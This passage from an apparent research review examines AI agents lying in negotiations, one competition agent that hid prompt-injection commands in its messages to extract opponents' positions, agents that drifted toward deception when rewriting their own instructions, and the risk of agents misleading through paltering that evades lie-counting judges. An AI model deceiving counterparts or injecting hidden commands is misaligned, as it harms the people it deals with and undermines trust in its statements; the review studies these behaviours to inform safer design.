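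An agent that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the gains on average, but a difference that large was unusual. A difference of one standard deviation, 0.575 lies per message, went with 1.9 points more of the gains. In the start-date example, where the total gain is $2,000, about three extra lies over six messages would be worth $37.

Reputation had the opposite sign. An agent whose reputation score was one standard deviation (7.8 points) further above its opponent's took 1.8 points less of the gains. Yet across the 13 models in the table, reputation and share of the gains have a positive correlation of about .74. One possible explanation is that better models write more considerate and consistent messages and also bargain better, but any given model gets a lower reputation score in the negotiations where it pushes harder.

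These are correlations, because nobody randomly assigned agents to lie. An agent that is bargaining hard may both lie more and refuse more concessions, and the refusals, rather than the lies, may win it a larger share. An agent may also make bolder claims when its opponent gives way easily. The reputation result has a similar problem, because the rating model's input showed who made the concessions, and the model may have given lower ratings to whoever came out ahead.

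The analysis also leaves out failed negotiations, which cancelled out the advantage of paltering in Rogers and colleagues' land-sale experiment and could do the same here. It also excludes the price negotiations, where lying was most common, so it can't show whether lying helped there.

Using AI models as judges adds some error. Two people independently scored 96 of the transcripts. GPT-5's counts of lies correlated at .76 with the average of the two people's counts, which correlated at .64 with each other, so GPT-5 was about as good as a person at counting lies. But a panel of eight AI judges agreed only modestly about lies, scoring .33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some judges were also slightly harsher or more lenient towards models from their own company, though excluding those scores moved no model by more than two places in the rankings. Random mistakes in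 counting lies would usually make the link between lying and the share of the gains look weaker than it is.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the exercises with agents that privately summarised the offers and planned their tactics before each message. In the price negotiations, this preparation cut GPT-5's lie rate from 0.29 to 0.13, while its share of the gains fell only from 63 to 60 percent against opponents with the same help. But GPT-4.1's lie rate rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and its share fell from 52 to 46 percent. Better preparation can therefore reduce lying, but developers can't rely on it to do so.

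### Warm, dominant and exploitative agents

PieArena compares different models, so it can't easily separate an agent's style from its ability. Vaccaro and colleagues kept the model constant. They ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for agents that all used the small model GPT-4o-mini. The agents negotiated with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job.

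The researchers scored how much each set of instructions emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached more deals and left their counterparts more satisfied. These agents claimed less in the deals they reached, but in the exercises with several issues they gained more overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached but created less value. Elfenbein and colleagues found much the same for assertive people.

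The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a trick that would not work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their negotiating positions. Whenever an opponent then offered less than it had revealed it would accept, the agent asked how it was supposed to agree to that. This agent ranked in the bottom 4 percent for counterparts' satisfaction.

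The best all-round agent relied on preparation. Before negotiating, it analysed its priorities, its price limits and the other side's likely interests, and it hid this analysis from opponents. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed, the 99th for value created and the 97th for counterparts' satisfaction. So preparation let an agent claim nearly as much value as the most successful exploitation did.

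This supports the second premise, since preparation also helps people claim more without deceit. But the results concern warmth and dominance rather than honesty, so the best agent may also have lied. The entrants also wrote their own instructions, and those who wrote warm ones may have been better at writing instructions.

Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose experiments that would avoid this problem by setting agents' warmth and dominance separately. People rarely manage to be very warm and very dominant at once, but an AI agent can be both for thousands of negotiations. The paper describes a method and has no results yet. It leaves open whether Machiavellianism is just high dominance with low warmth. It probably isn't, since a good con artist can seem very warm, so experimenters would need to vary honesty separately.

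Results from agents negotiating with each other may not hold when one side is human. The MIT competition offers some reassurance, because people's satisfaction after negotiating with the agents correlated at .54 with the satisfaction scores of AI counterparts. The findings in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) are less encouraging. Cohen, Zheng and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated conversations, including hiring negotiations and cases where an AI agent had a motive to hide something, and then repeated the design with 290 people. The simulated users' personalities strongly influenced the results. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it showed some of its reasoning. However, only 25 of the 290 people scored low on agreeableness, so the study was unlikely to detect any effect of that trait.

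### How well AI persuades people

AI systems' willingness to manipulate matters more if they are good at influencing people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, show that they are very good at it. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI models and human persuaders tried to change people's minds by text. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more.

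In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as strongly associated with changing people's minds as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated (.05) to whether listeners thought they were being lied to.

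An AI system therefore doesn't need unusual insight into people to mislead them. Human liars also benefit from listeners who can barely tell lies from truth, but they can't produce plausible claims nearly as fast. But if true claims persuade as well as false ones, a developer could train a model to be accurate without making it much less persuasive, as long as there are enough true claims to make.

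These experiments measured persuasion, which can be honest, and listeners had nothing to bargain over. A supplier who loses money by agreeing has more reason than those listeners to check what an AI system tells them. The effects also faded. Among people contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. But a signed contract remains binding even if the persuasion wears off.

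### Guilt, memory and reputation

Among people, deceit often fails to benefit the liar because liars feel guilty, victims retaliate and others hear about it. An AI system may lack anything like guilt to restrain it when a lie is hard to discover. This may matter less than it seems, since guilt did not stop most of the sellers who could deceive their buyer in Van Zant and colleagues' first study.

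Reputation works differently when one system runs as thousands of copies. Suppose an agent can gain $20 with a lie that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery. If discovery only loses one customer, whose future orders are worth $900, the expected loss is 90 cents and the lie pays. If the discovery becomes a news story and costs the company $100,000 in business, the expected loss is $100 and the lie doesn't pay. So a discovered lie costs more than a human negotiator's would if customers know that the copies are all the same system, and less if the company can relaunch the system under another name. The company bears the loss, and the agent will take it into account only if someone has trained or instructed it to.

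Memory also matters, because an agent that can't remember earlier conversations can't avoid someone who cheated it yesterday. When researchers give agents memory, reputations can form. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), five agents played 188 games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest. Agents with good reputations got onto teams 46 percent more often. But a good reputation from one game was not a reliable guide to the next, because the game assigned roles at random each time and players described the same agent as "straightforward" when it was on the good side and "subtle" when it was on the evil side.

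Agents may also fail to act on what they learn. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five agents negotiate a series of projects, each needing four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each game, the others updated scores for how much they trusted each participant, and carried only these scores into the next game. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not reliably help them reach agreements. The scores raised the agreement rate, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers told the agents how to use them.

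In the repeated ultimatum game, most human players who discovered a lie refused the next offer, even though this meant giving up their own share. If AI agents notice dishonesty but don't change their behavior, lying to them is less risky than lying to people.

Repetition doesn't necessarily correct the problem. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), agents planned their moves privately, announced what they intended to do and then acted. Groups that mixed models had consistent winners and losers because the models interpreted announcements differently, and the pattern lasted through ten rounds of play. The results varied a lot with the game and the pairing, so they don't show that liars generally win. But the second premise looks doubtful for agents that negotiate with each other, since whether they retaliate may depend on how developers design them.

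### Training on the results of deals

Developers can also give an agent a motive to deceive by rewarding it for the terms it gets. If lying does win an extra 1.9 points, the gain hardly matters in one negotiation, but training that compares thousands of negotiations could reinforce lying.

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two AI agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, such as a technology project. Each agent knew its own true capabilities, but the client, another AI model, knew only what the agents told it. Even without permission to deceive, the agents made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-message bids. Explicit permission made them lie more but did not reliably win them more contracts.

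The agents then reviewed how a session had gone and rewrote their own instructions. In the version that allowed deception, this rewriting raised the win rate of one model, Qwen3-Max, from 12 to 56 percent, and the model also lied more. Ying and colleagues report that agents drifted towards deception even when nobody steered them towards it, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones.

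Calling deception "evolutionarily stable" is too strong because each agent revised its instructions only once. Rewriting instructions is also different from training the model itself. And because the client never learned the truth, the experiment removed the main reason not to lie in a repeated relationship. Still, a developer who rewards an agent for the price on the day it signs a deal would also be ignoring what happens if a lie is discovered later. Rewarding it for how the deal works out a year later would allow time for lies to be discovered and affect the reward.

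Developers can also train honesty separately from negotiating skill, which employers can hardly do with people. During training, they can penalise false statements while rewarding good terms. They can also check the results more easily than with human negotiators, by comparing what an agent said with what it knew. Zhu and colleagues had records of both for more than 25,000 AI transcripts. Grok 4 had a low lie rate and respectable results, which suggests that an agent can be honest without doing much worse in negotiations.

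But an agent may learn to avoid only the lies that its judge counts. PieArena's judge doesn't count paltering, which misled the sellers in Rogers and colleagues' study nearly as well as lying did. A developer who used the same definition of lying in training could produce an agent that never states a falsehood but still misleads people.

### AI mediators

PieArena and the MIT competition tested negotiators, so conclusions about AI mediators rely more on theory. A developer who trains a mediator to settle as many disputes as possible would produce one like Kydd's mediator, who cares only about peace and will vouch for either side, even an unreliable one. Rewarding an AI mediator for agreements that last, and penalising it for those that collapse, would give it more reason to be honest.

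An AI mediator might also find it easier to win people's confidence. Myerson's mediator has to stick to a known rule, and people may doubt that a human would. In Casella and colleagues' experiment, weak players confided more readily in the computer than in a human mediator. But that computer followed a simple rule displayed on the screen. A language model may follow its instructions less reliably, and the parties can't confirm that it will follow them just by reading them.

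The mediator also cannot show everyone its reasoning, because that would reveal what the other side had said in confidence. Cohen and colleagues found that people responded strongly to this kind of openness. If both sides agreed beforehand, an independent auditor could instead compare the mediator's private conversations with each side. The auditor could then catch a mediator that invented a demand in order to drop it later, which the parties themselves would be unlikely to notice.
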